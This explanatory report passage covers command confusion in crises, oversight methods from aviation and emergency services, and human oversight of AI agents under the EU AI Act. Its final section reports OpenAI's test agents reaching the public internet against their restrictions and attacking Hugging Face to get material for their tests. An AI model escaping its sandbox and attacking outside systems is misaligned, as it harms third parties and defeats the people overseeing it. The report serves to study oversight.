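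Japan's investigators published their report eleven days after the Überlingen collision. They asked the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to settle which order pilots should follow when two conflicted. Aviation authorities had known about such conflicts for 17 months, but pilots still had no common rule.

ICAO ruled in November 2003 that a TCAS order takes precedence over a controller's instruction. The pilot must follow the order at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into a mountain. The pilot must also tell the controller, who must then stop giving that aircraft instructions about its path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

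The BFU had argued that TCAS makes sense only if every crew in the world obeys it, because there is no time to check with the controller. This is a good argument for obeying a system that coordinates two aircraft within seconds, but it does not show that pilots should always defer to automation. Pilots who deferred to MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that could act on one faulty sensor, would have flown into the ground.

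The best time to find unclear command is before a shift. An observer could have asked two pilots, "The controller says down and TCAS says up, so what do you do?", and heard different answers. In the cockpit, the problem showed when two crew members repeated opposite orders with about half a minute left.

### Two claims to command: Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating drilling rig with two commanders, both employed by its owner, Transocean. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to a well. The master, a ship's captain, was in charge when it was moving or in an emergency. Someone therefore had to recognise that trouble in the well had become an emergency before command could pass from the manager to the master.

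On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig was connected to BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. It had an emergency disconnect system, which was supposed to cut the drill pipe, seal the well at the seabed and release the rig so it could move away.

- Early in the evening, the crew misread a pressure test and believed that they had sealed the well. They began to replace the heavy drilling mud that held back the oil and gas with seawater.
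- At about 9:40 p.m., mud burst onto the drilling floor. The drilling crew thought that they could still control the well. They closed part of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed, and did not disconnect.
- At about 9:49, gas exploded and the rig lost power. The installation manager was in the shower. The master was on the bridge.
- The supervisor of the seabed equipment ran to the bridge to disconnect the rig. He testified that the master told him to calm down and said that they were not disconnecting. According to the US Coast Guard's 2011 investigation, the master then asked the installation manager for permission.
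- Within about eight minutes of the explosion, the supervisor had pressed the button. Lights on the panel changed as if the system was working, but the rig stayed connected.

The fire burned until the rig sank on 22 April. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

The Coast Guard found that command did not pass to the master when the explosions began, and that confusion over who was in charge may have affected the decision to disconnect. It attributed the divided command partly to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig. Transocean said it strongly disagreed with key findings in the report.

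Even on the Coast Guard's account, the delay on the bridge may have made no difference. The explosion had probably damaged the cables that carried the signal to the seabed, so pressing the button a minute earlier might also have failed. The eleven men who died had been working in or near the drilling area, where the explosions and fire were worst.

The nine minutes before the explosion mattered more, because the cables were still intact. In that time, the people who could have disconnected the rig either did not know how bad the problem was or thought they could contain it. Divided command may have discouraged the bridge crew from stepping in, but the main failures were the misread test and the late recognition of the blowout.

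Even a working signal might not have sealed the well. Engineers who examined the blowout preventer for the US government concluded in 2011 that its cutting blades had most likely closed two days after the explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that they had probably closed on the night of the explosion. Both said bent drill pipe had prevented a clean cut. A successful disconnection might therefore have moved the rig away from the fire without stopping the oil.

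Months before the fire, anyone reading the two job descriptions could have spotted the problem by asking what would happen if the rig was connected to a well and on fire. On the night, another sign was that the master asked for permission to use an emergency control. Written authority like the van company's should make such a request unnecessary.

### Spotting unclear command early

These signs are easier to see after an accident than during one. Nobody has counted how often they appear on shifts that end well, and junior pilots probably often defer to experienced colleagues on flights where nothing goes wrong. A sign is therefore a reason to ask a question, but it doesn't prove that command has broken down.

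Someone with no urgent task in the response is best placed to ask who is in charge, because the people at the controls may be too busy to notice that it is unclear. At the van company, this could be a trainee or the technical adviser. The company should tell everyone in advance that asking is part of the job, or a trainee will hesitate to ask a depot manager. It can also ask each person the questions separately during a quiet shift and compare the answers.

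| Problem | Early sign | Question to ask | How it could look in the van control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is clearly in charge (Air France 447) | The commander leaves without naming a replacement in front of everyone, or someone other than the replacement makes the decisions. | "Who is in command now, and does everyone here agree?" | The supervisor goes for a meal and tells four assistants to keep an eye on things. The most experienced one starts giving orders. |
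| Control has moved unnoticed (USS John S. McCain) | Someone changes who controls what, and nobody says aloud what they now have. Soon afterwards, a person reports that working equipment has failed. | "Which desk has control of this, and what does its screen show?" | An assistant's vans stop responding, and he reports a radio fault. The software has moved them to a colleague's screen. |
| A person and a machine disagree (Überlingen) | Two people repeat opposite orders, or staff give different answers when asked which order wins. | "If the screen and the supervisor disagree, which do we follow?" | The supervisor tells an assistant to move a van out of a junction, but the software orders it to stay because it has detected a pedestrian. |
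| Two people have a claim to command (Deepwater Horizon) | Someone asks for permission to use an emergency control, or staff look from one manager to the other before acting. | "If both of you are here, whose order do we follow?" | The depot manager arrives and starts giving orders before the former driver has handed over. |

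## Command methods from aviation, the armed forces and the fire service

Fire chiefs, pilots and military officers know the problem that the van company's assistants face when two people give them orders. They have developed procedures that settle who is in command, who does which job and what people should do when they cannot reach their commander. The van company could learn some of these procedures in an afternoon, but others work only among people who have practised together, so its staff would have to do the same.

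### The Incident Command System

In 1970, wildfires burned more than half a million acres of California in 13 days and destroyed about 700 buildings. The death toll was 16 according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, and 13 according to O'Reilly's *The Incident Management System (IMS)*. Firefighters from different agencies struggled to work together because, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System*, too many people reported to one supervisor, radios were incompatible, agencies used different terms and lines of authority were unclear. Vague or missing objectives were probably the worst problem.

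Congress funded research in 1971, and a year later the Forest Service joined state and local fire agencies in a programme called FIRESCOPE. In 1976 they agreed on common terms and procedures for their new Incident Command System (ICS). By 1981, major fire agencies throughout Southern California were using it, increasingly for incidents other than fires. It later became the US national standard for emergencies of all kinds.

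A commander sets it up in five steps:

1. **Take command aloud.** The organisation responsible for the incident names one incident commander, who tells everyone that they are in charge.
2. **Set objectives with a time limit.** "Clear the tram lines by seven" is an objective. "Sort out the vans" is not.
3. **Hand over functions as the work grows.** Operations carries out the plan. Planning tracks the situation and works out what comes next, logistics finds people and equipment, and finance and administration records the costs.
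4. **Give everyone one superior.** This is unity of command. An assistant who receives an order from anyone else refers that person to the assistant's own superior.
5. **Split any group that becomes too large for its leader.** The new leaders report to the old one.

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's guide *NIMS Basic* (2006) advises filling only the posts that the task requires, so a small incident does not need four section chiefs. The next person up does the work of any empty post, and the commander closes posts that are no longer needed. On a quiet night, the former driver therefore does the work of every post.

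Span of control, the number of people one supervisor manages, determines when to split a group. FEMA's *NIMS Management* recommends five subordinates for each supervisor, with a normal range of three to seven, but calls the ratio a guideline. The ratio applies to people, so it does not show how many vans an assistant can handle.

Following the ratio leaves fewer assistants to answer requests. In the invented blackout, the van company has 24 assistants once its reserve has logged in, and it needs more than 20 of them answering requests to keep up. If it makes five of them team leaders, only 19 are left and the backlog grows. With three leaders directing seven assistants each, 21 are still answering, which is just enough. The company should either accept the wider span or train leaders who are not part of the reserve.

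### Handing over command

A more qualified person does not automatically take command on arrival. According to FEMA's *Lesson 7 Overview*, that person may take over under the agency's rules, leave the current commander in place and watch, or ask for someone even more qualified. The depot manager can therefore enter the control room without taking command.

If the depot manager takes over, she can follow the five steps in *Transfer of Command*, a FEMA training sheet. She first assesses the situation with the driver she is replacing, who then briefs her, face to face if possible. She chooses a suitable moment for the transfer and arranges for everyone to be told when it takes effect. Finally, she may give the former driver another job in the response, so that the team can still use the driver's knowledge of the incident.

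The briefing covers 11 items. Suppose a faulty update has stopped 120 vans:

| Item | What the former driver tells the depot manager |
|---|---|
| History | "The update went out at five. By ten past, 120 vans had stopped, and I parked the other 180." |
| Priorities and objectives | "Hospital entrances first, then tram lines. I want both clear by six." |
| Current plan | "Crews are driving those vans away by hand. The rest stay put." |
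| Resource assignments | "Two crews are at the hospital and one is on the tram line." |
| Organisation | "The assistants and crews report to me. The engineer advises." |
| Resources ordered or needed | "Two tow trucks arrive at 5:40. We need four more drivers." |
| Facilities | "Crews meet at the north depot." |
| Communications | "Three office workers are answering the emergency line." |
| Constraints | "No van restarts until we know the cause." |
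| What could happen next | "The football ends at seven, and those streets will fill up." |
| Delegation of authority | "You can spend 30,000 euros. I keep the power to stop vans." |

This takes about a minute to say. The former driver can write it on ICS Form 201, a short form with space for the objectives, a sketch map, the actions so far, the organisation and the resources. The form also helps the next commander check details that people may have forgotten, such as who ordered the tow trucks.

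### Who has the controls

Two pilots need a faster way to exchange control of an aircraft. In one version, from *Positive transfer of controls* (2008), an instructor who wants a student to fly says, "You have the flight controls." The student answers, "I have the flight controls." The instructor repeats the first sentence and looks to confirm that the student has them.

An instructor can also use the exchange to take the aircraft back. In *Positive exchange of controls*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, the instructor says "I have the controls", hears the student confirm it, and says it again. *Assuming Control of the Aircraft*, from a US Navy flight manual, lets either pilot start the exchange but requires the word "controls". Navy pilots all use the same wording because they fly with many different colleagues. The magazine *Flying* warns that a misunderstanding can leave both pilots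 trying to fly, or neither.

An assistant can hand over vans in the same way by saying, "You have vans 40 to 52." The colleague repeats the numbers and checks that those vans are on her screen before the first assistant stops supervising them. The check matters more in a control room than in a small aircraft, because two people can agree aloud on a transfer that the software has not made.

Airlines also have one pilot fly and manage the flight path while the other monitors where the aircraft is and where it is heading. A 2015 Federal Aviation Administration safety alert, described in 50SkyShades' *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles*, found that airlines' manuals did not always define these jobs clearly. A pilot who has to do something distracting should swap duties with the other pilot.

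The agency once called the second pilot the "pilot not flying". In 2003, it began to emphasise "pilot monitoring" instead. A later committee recommendation to the FAA explains that it made better sense to describe people by what they do. The van company should likewise have one person watch the fleet map and touch nothing during a large incident, and "monitor" is a better title for that job than "spare assistant".

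### How a junior member challenges a captain

Monitoring does little good if the person who notices a problem does not raise it firmly. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other crew members mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make him land. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

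That accident helped persuade airlines to adopt crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to use all the people and information available to them. Captains practise asking crew members for their doubts and sharing out the work, and junior members practise raising concerns. The committee recommended to the FAA that training cover what to say, how to say it and when to speak up.

The wording varies between airlines, but a challenge usually becomes firmer in stages:

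1. **State the fact.** "We are 300 feet below our height."
2. **Name the captain, the danger and the remedy.** "Captain, we could hit the ridge. Climb to 4,000 feet now."
3. **Act if the danger is immediate and the captain does not respond.** The junior pilot says "I have the controls" and climbs.

Junior staff often start by hinting at a problem with a question, such as "Is that the right height?" A busy captain can answer "yes" without looking. A statement of fact is harder to dismiss, and a proposed remedy gives the captain something to do at once.

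Before the flight, a good captain asks the rest of the crew to speak up. When a junior pilot raises a concern during the flight, the captain checks the instrument, even if the concern turns out to be wrong. Someone who gets a sarcastic reply may not speak up again.

A remote assistant cannot take over the depot manager's job. But anyone at the van company who sees an immediate danger may stop the vans concerned, so an assistant whose warning is ignored can stop them and argue the point afterward.

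### Commander's intent and command by negation

Radio links fail in battle, and a plan can be out of date within minutes. Armies therefore tell subordinates what an operation is for as well as what to do. A commander's intent is a short statement of the purpose, the key tasks and the outcome the commander wants. When the plan no longer fits, subordinates choose another way to reach that outcome.

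During the faulty update, the depot manager could state her intent in four sentences: "We are keeping the emergency services and trams moving. Clear those routes, and keep the city informed. By eight, I want every van parked legally or back at a depot. Late parcels do not matter tonight." An assistant who then loses contact with her knows he can spend half an hour clearing an ambulance route, even if that delays 40 deliveries.

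The last sentence is the most useful because it states what people may sacrifice. "Safety first and good service to customers" would leave the assistant to guess this. The commander should also ask subordinates to explain in their own words what they are going to do, which armies call a back-brief. If an assistant says he will start with the oldest requests, the commander knows he has misunderstood.

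Command by negation goes further and lets subordinates act without waiting for approval. In the US Navy's version, a senior commander puts other officers in charge of tasks such as air defence. They act within agreed limits and report what they are doing, while the commander listens and steps in only to stop or change something. This lets them respond to an attack by fast missiles, when there is no time to ask permission for each shot.

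To use the method, the van company must define the limits before the incident. An assistant then says, "I am moving the parked vans out of Mill Street in one minute," and does so unless the depot manager says no. This saves her from approving dozens of routine moves.

The weakness of command by negation is that a silent commander may agree, may be on the telephone or may not have heard. The method therefore suits actions that are safe and easy to reverse, such as parking vans or halting them. Restarting 120 vans after a fault should require a spoken yes.

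### Evidence that the methods work

Researchers have tested crew resource management (CRM) training more thoroughly than the other methods. A 2008 meta-analysis of 16 evaluations by Paul O'Connor and colleagues found that participants liked the training, and that it had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. There was too little evidence to show whether it prevented accidents. Airline accidents are so rare that even a useful course may not visibly change the accident rate.

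Deaths after surgery are more common, so the effect on outcomes is easier to measure in hospitals. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams in methods based on CRM with 34 that had not yet. Deaths fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals and by 7 per cent in the others.

This is encouraging, but the trained hospitals started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15, and both groups ended with 14. Some of the larger fall in the trained hospitals may therefore have been catching up. The researchers did not assign the training at random, and it also included briefings and checklists, so the study cannot show how much of the fall came from junior staff speaking up.

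Subordinates often misread commander's intent. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, studied four battalions and published his results in 2000. He gave company commanders an order from their own battalion commander, followed by events that the order did not cover. Their decisions matched what the battalion commander wanted in only about a third of cases. These were trained officers interpreting the intent of someone they worked for, so a van company has little reason to expect its office workers to do better without practice.

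Evidence on the Incident Command System comes mostly from case studies. In a 2001 study of a fire department, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts examined how such a bureaucratic system could produce flexible and reliable organisations. They found that officers could add or remove parts of the structure and let authority move to people with the right expertise. Firefighters could improvise within limits, and the department worked to maintain a shared picture of the incident. Bigley and Roberts explained how the system can work, but did not compare the department with one organised differently.

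Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, examined nine disasters to which FEMA had sent urban search and rescue teams. They found that the Incident Command System worked best when the responders belonged to a community, when the demands were routine for them, and when few new groups and ways of working emerged during the disaster. They called it a partial solution and predicted that making it the basis of all US disaster management would probably not work as intended.

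Defenders reply that the fault lies in how agencies use the system. Some argue that the national version simplified FIRESCOPE's original and lost important tasks, especially in long-range planning. Defenders can also cite *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi*, which concludes that state and federal officials used joint command successfully there in 2005, in a catastrophe that was not routine for any of them. William Carwile, who wrote the paper, was the senior federal coordinator in that response, so he was partly judging his own work.

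Replying that the system needs responders who know the full version and have practised it together concedes much of the criticism, because Buck and colleagues found something close to that. The views of experienced users cannot settle the question either. Cole's 25-year evaluation, *The Incident Command System* (2000), was based on practitioners in California, where fire agencies had used the system longest. Williams (2023) reports that opinions still vary greatly and that the literature has no comprehensive evaluation of experiences across the emergency services.

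### What transfers to automation failures

Which methods are useful depends on the time available. With half a minute, as in a cockpit, people can use short phrases and rules they already know, such as which of two conflicting orders to follow. A failure that lasts hours leaves time for the whole Incident Command System, including relief commanders and someone to arrange food.

A failure can also change from one kind to another. The former driver has to park the fleet within minutes, without waiting for anyone to write an objective or appoint a section chief. But if the incident goes on for six hours, she should set up a command structure rather than run it by shouting across the room.

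An automation failure differs from a fire in ways that affect command. A fire chief can usually see smoke and flames, but the depot manager sees a screen that may depend on the same faulty data as the vans, so she needs a report from the street before she trusts it. One click can also move 300 vans, so a single assistant can make a mistake as large as one that would involve a whole brigade at a fire. The company should require a second person to confirm any order that moves the whole fleet.

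Civilian firms lack much of what makes these methods work elsewhere. Soldiers and firefighters train together often and have visible ranks, while the van company's reserve includes office workers who may never have met the night assistants. The company should copy the one-page briefing and the spoken exchange, and leave out most of the titles and abbreviations. It can add commander's intent and command by negation later, once the depot manager has heard enough back-briefs to know how her staff interpret her orders.

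Software companies have adapted the fire service's command system. O'Reilly's chapter introduces it to people who run computer systems, and Google described a version in its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. In Google's version, an incident commander assigns the work, and only the operations team may change the affected computer system. Other people handle communication and planning, and the commander keeps a shared document that everyone can read. Before leaving, a commander who hands over must wait for a firm acknowledgement.

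Limiting who may change the system would have helped Knight Capital, where engineers spread the fault to seven more servers while trying to repair it. Knight would still have needed someone to decide to stop trading. The software version is also designed for people who can work together by telephone and chat, which suits the van company's engineer at home. However, many software firms can quickly restore the previous version of a program, which would not move a van off a tram line.

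### When a city commands a private fleet

A large failure usually involves more than one organisation, and it may be that none has the right to command the others. The Incident Command System handles this through unified command, in which leaders from each organisation agree on one set of objectives. Carwile gives four tests for choosing these leaders: authority, working in the same place, parity and a common understanding. In Mississippi, officials also made joint decisions at lower levels, so staff did not have to send every disagreement to the top.

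California lets local emergency officials direct a private fleet without joining the company's chain of command. They issue a geofencing directive, an electronic order that gives companies two minutes to direct their fleets out of an area. Under California DMV rules, no more fleet vehicles may enter until the incident is over. If a company's vehicles violate the restriction, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

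The directive resembles a commander's intent because the official says where vehicles must not be and lets the company choose the routes. This division of work is sensible because a fire officer knows where the fire engines need to go but cannot see the fleet's map, while the company knows which streets its vehicles can use.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's order, so the company can meet it even if a van with a broken steering motor remains in the street. Forty vans leaving at once could also block the road that residents are using to escape. The company should obey first, then immediately telephone the official to say how many vans are inside, which ones cannot move and which way the others will leave. It should also ask the city in advance whose order to follow if the police and the fire service close different streets.

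### A drill for the van fleet

The van company tests its command methods in a 45-minute drill twice a year. It uses the simulator in a separate room while another shift runs the real fleet. The former driver starts as supervisor, with four assistants, the engineer, an office worker on the emergency line and a trainee whose job is to ask who is in command. The depot manager joins later.

A manager from another depot runs the drill and plays the callers from outside. Two observers record the times and the spoken exchanges. The team knows the date but not the faults:

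| Minute | Injected fault | What the team should do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A faulty update stops 120 vans. | The former driver orders the others to park clear of junctions. | Order within 2 minutes |
| 4 | The software moves six vans to another assistant's screen. | The assistants check both screens and exchange control aloud. | Settled within 1 minute of the first failed command |
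| 8 | The depot manager arrives. | The former driver briefs her, and they announce the transfer. | All 11 items within 3 minutes, and no orders from the depot manager before the transfer |
| 16 | A city official closes the district around the hospital. | The team orders out the vans that can move safely and reports the rest. | Order within 2 minutes, report within 5 |
| 22 | On a secret instruction, the depot manager tells crews to leave recovered vans in an ambulance route. | Someone challenges her, states the danger and proposes another street. | Challenge within 30 seconds, and no van left there |
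| 28 | The depot manager's headset fails for five minutes. | The team follows her intent and announces its actions. | Nobody waits more than 1 minute for permission to do a routine task |
| 36 | A sales manager demands a restart before the engineer has found the cause. | The former driver and the engineer refuse. | No van restarts |

At minutes 14 and 34, the simulation pauses. All nine people write down who is in command and the most important objective, without looking at each other's answers. Everyone must name the same commander, and at least eight must give the right objective. The company chose these pass marks itself, apart from the two-minute limit in California's rules, and will change them if they prove too easy or impossible to meet.

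The observers measure recovery from mistakes as well as speed. If someone forgets to announce a transfer but a colleague notices and corrects the omission within 20 seconds, the team has shown that it can catch a mistake. They record both the slip and the correction so the company knows whether it depends on one alert person to catch mistakes.

### How a failed drill looks

The team's first attempt starts well. The former driver parks the unaffected vans after 80 seconds, and the assistants find the six missing vans in time. The depot manager arrives at minute 8 and asks what happened. The former driver gets through four items before the telephone interrupts her. At minute 10, the depot manager sees on the map that a van is in front of the hospital and sends a crew there that is already on its way to the tram line.

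At minute 14, five people write that the former driver is in command, and four write that the depot manager is. Each of the two women has named herself. The trainee had noticed the problem two minutes earlier but did not want to interrupt.

The city's directive arrives at minute 16 and exposes a fault in the company's rules. Fifteen of the vans parked in the hospital district never received the update and could drive away. The former driver points out that under the authority statement, no van may restart after a fleet-wide stop until the engineer has found the cause. The engineer thinks these vans are safe. They argue, and the order goes out at minute 21, three minutes late.

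At minute 22, the depot manager says where she wants the recovered vans, and an assistant asks, "Isn't that near the hospital?" The manager says yes and carries on. Crews leave seven simulated vans on the ambulance route before the engineer objects. After that, the team does better. The assistants keep working when the headset fails, and the former driver refuses the restart.

The team has failed, and its failures need different remedies. The depot manager has to practise receiving a briefing without giving orders, and the trainee and the assistants have to practise making plain challenges. More practice would not settle the argument about the 15 vans, so the accountable manager amends the authority statement. A van without the faulty update may now leave an area that an official has closed, if the engineer confirms which version it is running.

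In the review, the depot manager speaks first and describes her own mistakes, which makes it easier for the trainee to explain why he stayed silent. The observers then play the recording, because people often remember giving a clear order when the recording has none. Within two weeks, the team repeats the handover, the directive and the challenge with different streets and callers. Until the team passes, a qualified manager from another depot is on call to command large incidents.

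## Assigning supervisors to AI systems and AI agents

The van company wants to use an AI agent to settle customers' complaints about lost parcels. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a database or a web browser. This one would handle 2,000 complaints a day, looking up each delivery and then paying or refusing a refund. Its mistakes are unlikely to injure anyone, but it could pay thieves, refuse refunds to honest customers or send private addresses to strangers.

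### What changes with a learned model

The engineers who write an ordinary refund program choose its rules and can look them up later. A learned model's rules come from examples, and even its developers cannot easily read them, so they find the model's limits mainly by testing.

Suppose the agent settles all 300 old complaints correctly in a trial. An agent that gets 1 per cent of cases wrong would pass this trial about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 2,000 complaints a day, it would make about 20 mistakes a day. The trial is also a poor guide to how the agent will handle complaints unlike the old ones, such as complaints about a new kind of fraud.

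The limits can change after the trial too. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a model's performance can drift over time. They add that the behavior of several models working together can be hard to interpret, and that supervising such a system in real time may not be feasible.

The agent's mistakes are also harder to spot. A van with a steering fault stops at the kerb, but an unjustified refusal from the agent is politely worded, includes the right parcel number and gives a plausible reason. If 1 per cent of letters are wrong and a supervisor reads 100 at random, she has a 63 per cent chance of reading at least one wrong letter. If she recognises only half of the wrong ones, her chance of catching at least one falls to 39 per cent.

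An AI agent can act faster than its supervisor can read. If the agent takes 30 steps a minute and the supervisor can follow six, after ten minutes she is 240 steps behind, which would take her another 40 minutes to read. The company therefore has to decide beforehand which steps the agent may not take alone.

For example, it could require her approval for refunds above 200 euros and for any message to another company. If this affects 2 per cent of complaints and each approval takes three minutes, she spends two hours a day on them. Checking all of the day's 2,000 complaints with the same care would take 100 hours, so she would soon approve them without reading.

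An experienced complaints clerk is the best person for this job because she knows what a fair decision looks like and the company can train her in oversight.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Its rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, which include certain software for employment decisions. Software that ranks applicants for the van company's jobs would probably count as high-risk, but the complaints agent probably would not.

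The first three paragraphs of the European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text, July 2026) require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

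The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable its supervisors to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples are for the van company's recruitment software:

| Clause | What the supervisor must be able to do | What this could require |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour | Test results for different groups of applicants, and a warning when the rankings shift |
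| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias | Judging some applications before seeing the ranking |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a score of 80 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of doing the job well |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Inviting an applicant whom the software ranked last |
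| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halting the ranking without losing applications or sending rejections |

Clause (b) offers the least protection, because people can know about automation bias and still show it. Clause (e) is harder to meet than it looks, because a stop button that ends the program halfway through sending 500 rejections does not leave the system in a safe state.

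The fifth paragraph adds a check for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" is important because two people who each miss one false match in five will together miss only one in 25 if they work independently. If the second person copies the first, they will still miss one in five.

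This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception is troubling because a false match can have some of its worst consequences in these areas, such as wrongful arrest.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out employers' own duty. Paragraph 2 requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons and ensure they have enough competence, training, authority and support. An employer therefore has to choose individuals and cannot leave the job to a department. The paragraph sets no minimum qualification, hours of training or limit on how many systems one person may supervise. "Support" should include enough time for each decision, since even a competent supervisor with a stop button can do little in ten seconds.

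Somebody needs the authority to stop the system because Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk covered by the Act. In that case, they must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months.

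### When these duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and biometric identification. For high-risk AI connected with products under the safety laws in Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

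These duties don't apply to systems on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that buys existing recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without a duty under Article 26(2) to appoint a competent supervisor. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

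The European Union also relaxed its AI literacy duty, which covers every kind of AI system, including the complaints agent. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development.

Guidance is still incomplete. The delay in preparing technical standards was one reason for the postponement, and the amended Act calls for European Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

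According to Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the Commission's draft guidelines on classifying systems do not allow a system to escape high-risk status through the addition of a person who cannot actually overturn its output. Employers should likewise check that any supervisor they appoint can actually overturn the system's output.

### Whether people catch AI errors

A supervisor with the power to overturn an output still has to notice that it is wrong. In a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023), 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Bauer reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance. That is a share of the errors, so it does not show how often the clinicians were wrong or whether the AI helped them overall.

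In Griffiths and colleagues' simulated air traffic task, students were slower to deal with missed conflicts when the automation normally acted for them. A supervisor may likewise be slower to react when an agent pays refunds itself than when it only recommends them.

Gaube and colleagues warn that supervisors can introduce errors and biases of their own, and that the system's explanations do not guarantee that people understand it. An employer can make these problems worse by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. If the complaints clerk's bonus depends on how many refunds she approves an hour, her training about automation bias will do little good.

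Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a supervisor's ability to override a system can't be seen in the system's output and fades when the system works well. A regulator can see that an employer appointed and trained someone, but this is poor evidence that the person would catch a mistake. Bauer's paper examines whether providers could prove this ability by pledging to pay compensation if the human fallback fails.

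An employer can measure more directly how many of an agent's errors a supervisor catches. The van company could add 50 wrong decisions to a replay of old complaints and count how many the clerk catches. If she catches 30, the company knows that her review misses about 40 per cent of such errors, and can give her more time, a better display or fewer cases. It should repeat the test after a few months in which the agent has made few errors, when she has had reason to trust it.

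### Describing supervisors in air traffic control

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework from a 2025 seminar of researchers in fields including computer science, psychology and law. They treat oversight as work that an organisation must deliberately assign and may divide among several people. Under the framework, the organisation writes down the composition, competence, authority and responsibility of each group of supervisors.

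In the air traffic control example, AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of collisions and recommends new flight paths. People oversee it at three levels. Controllers and their shift supervisors work in real time, while engineers and senior controllers look for patterns across many decisions. Compliance staff check that the organisation follows the rules.

| | Real-time oversight | Oversight of the whole system | Compliance |
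|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Controllers and shift supervisors | Experienced controllers, safety engineers, AI developers and data scientists | Compliance officers, auditors and safety assurance staff |
| Competence | Traffic, aircraft, weather and local airspace, with supervisors also knowing how the systems behave | Air traffic control combined with AI and software | Aviation standards and regulation |
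| Authority | Override AI advice, disable a faulty system, move work between people and call technical staff | None listed | Demand evidence, order corrections, and approve or suspend systems and people |
| Responsibility | Controllers prevent incidents in and around their sector, and supervisors watch for conflicts and uneven workload across sectors | Find repeated errors, trace their causes and improve the system | Find breaches of the rules and coordinate corrections |

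The missing entry under authority is a serious gap. Suppose the data scientists are the first to discover that the collision predictor has been getting worse for a month. The example does not give them the power to withdraw it. They should have that power, or a named person who has it should be required to answer them within a set time.

Controllers and shift supervisors have the opposite problem, because both may override the AI. Gaube and colleagues list heavy workload and unclear responsibility between the two as risks. In their hiring example, too, two designated supervisors might each leave a problem to the other. The written description should therefore specify who decides when a controller and a shift supervisor are both present.

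They also warn that an organisation can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, which resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. Filling in the template can expose this before an accident. But the researchers tested the template on four examples, including air traffic control and hiring, and did not measure whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

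Air traffic control also differs from most work with agents because nobody can pause an aircraft in flight. Many control centres have a basic backup system with just enough functions for every aircraft to land. The complaints agent can stop, and a clerk can deal with the urgent refunds by hand.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack computer systems. The agents were not supposed to have access to the public internet during the tests, but they gained access and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them solve the tests.

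Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The time Hugging Face took to end the attack comes from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

| Date (UTC) | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders linked it to a hacking test in which agents were leaving messages for one another. | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required. |
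| 5 July | After the agents' activity had made an internal service unavailable, responders found signs of a break-in. | They opened a security incident at 19:50, took the service offline that day and began repairs. |
| 7 July | OpenAI had replaced the damaged service. | It resumed the hacking tests. |
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face detected the attack. | It ended the attack two days after detecting it. |
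| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. |
| 19 July | Another alert reached OpenAI at 12:03. | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. |
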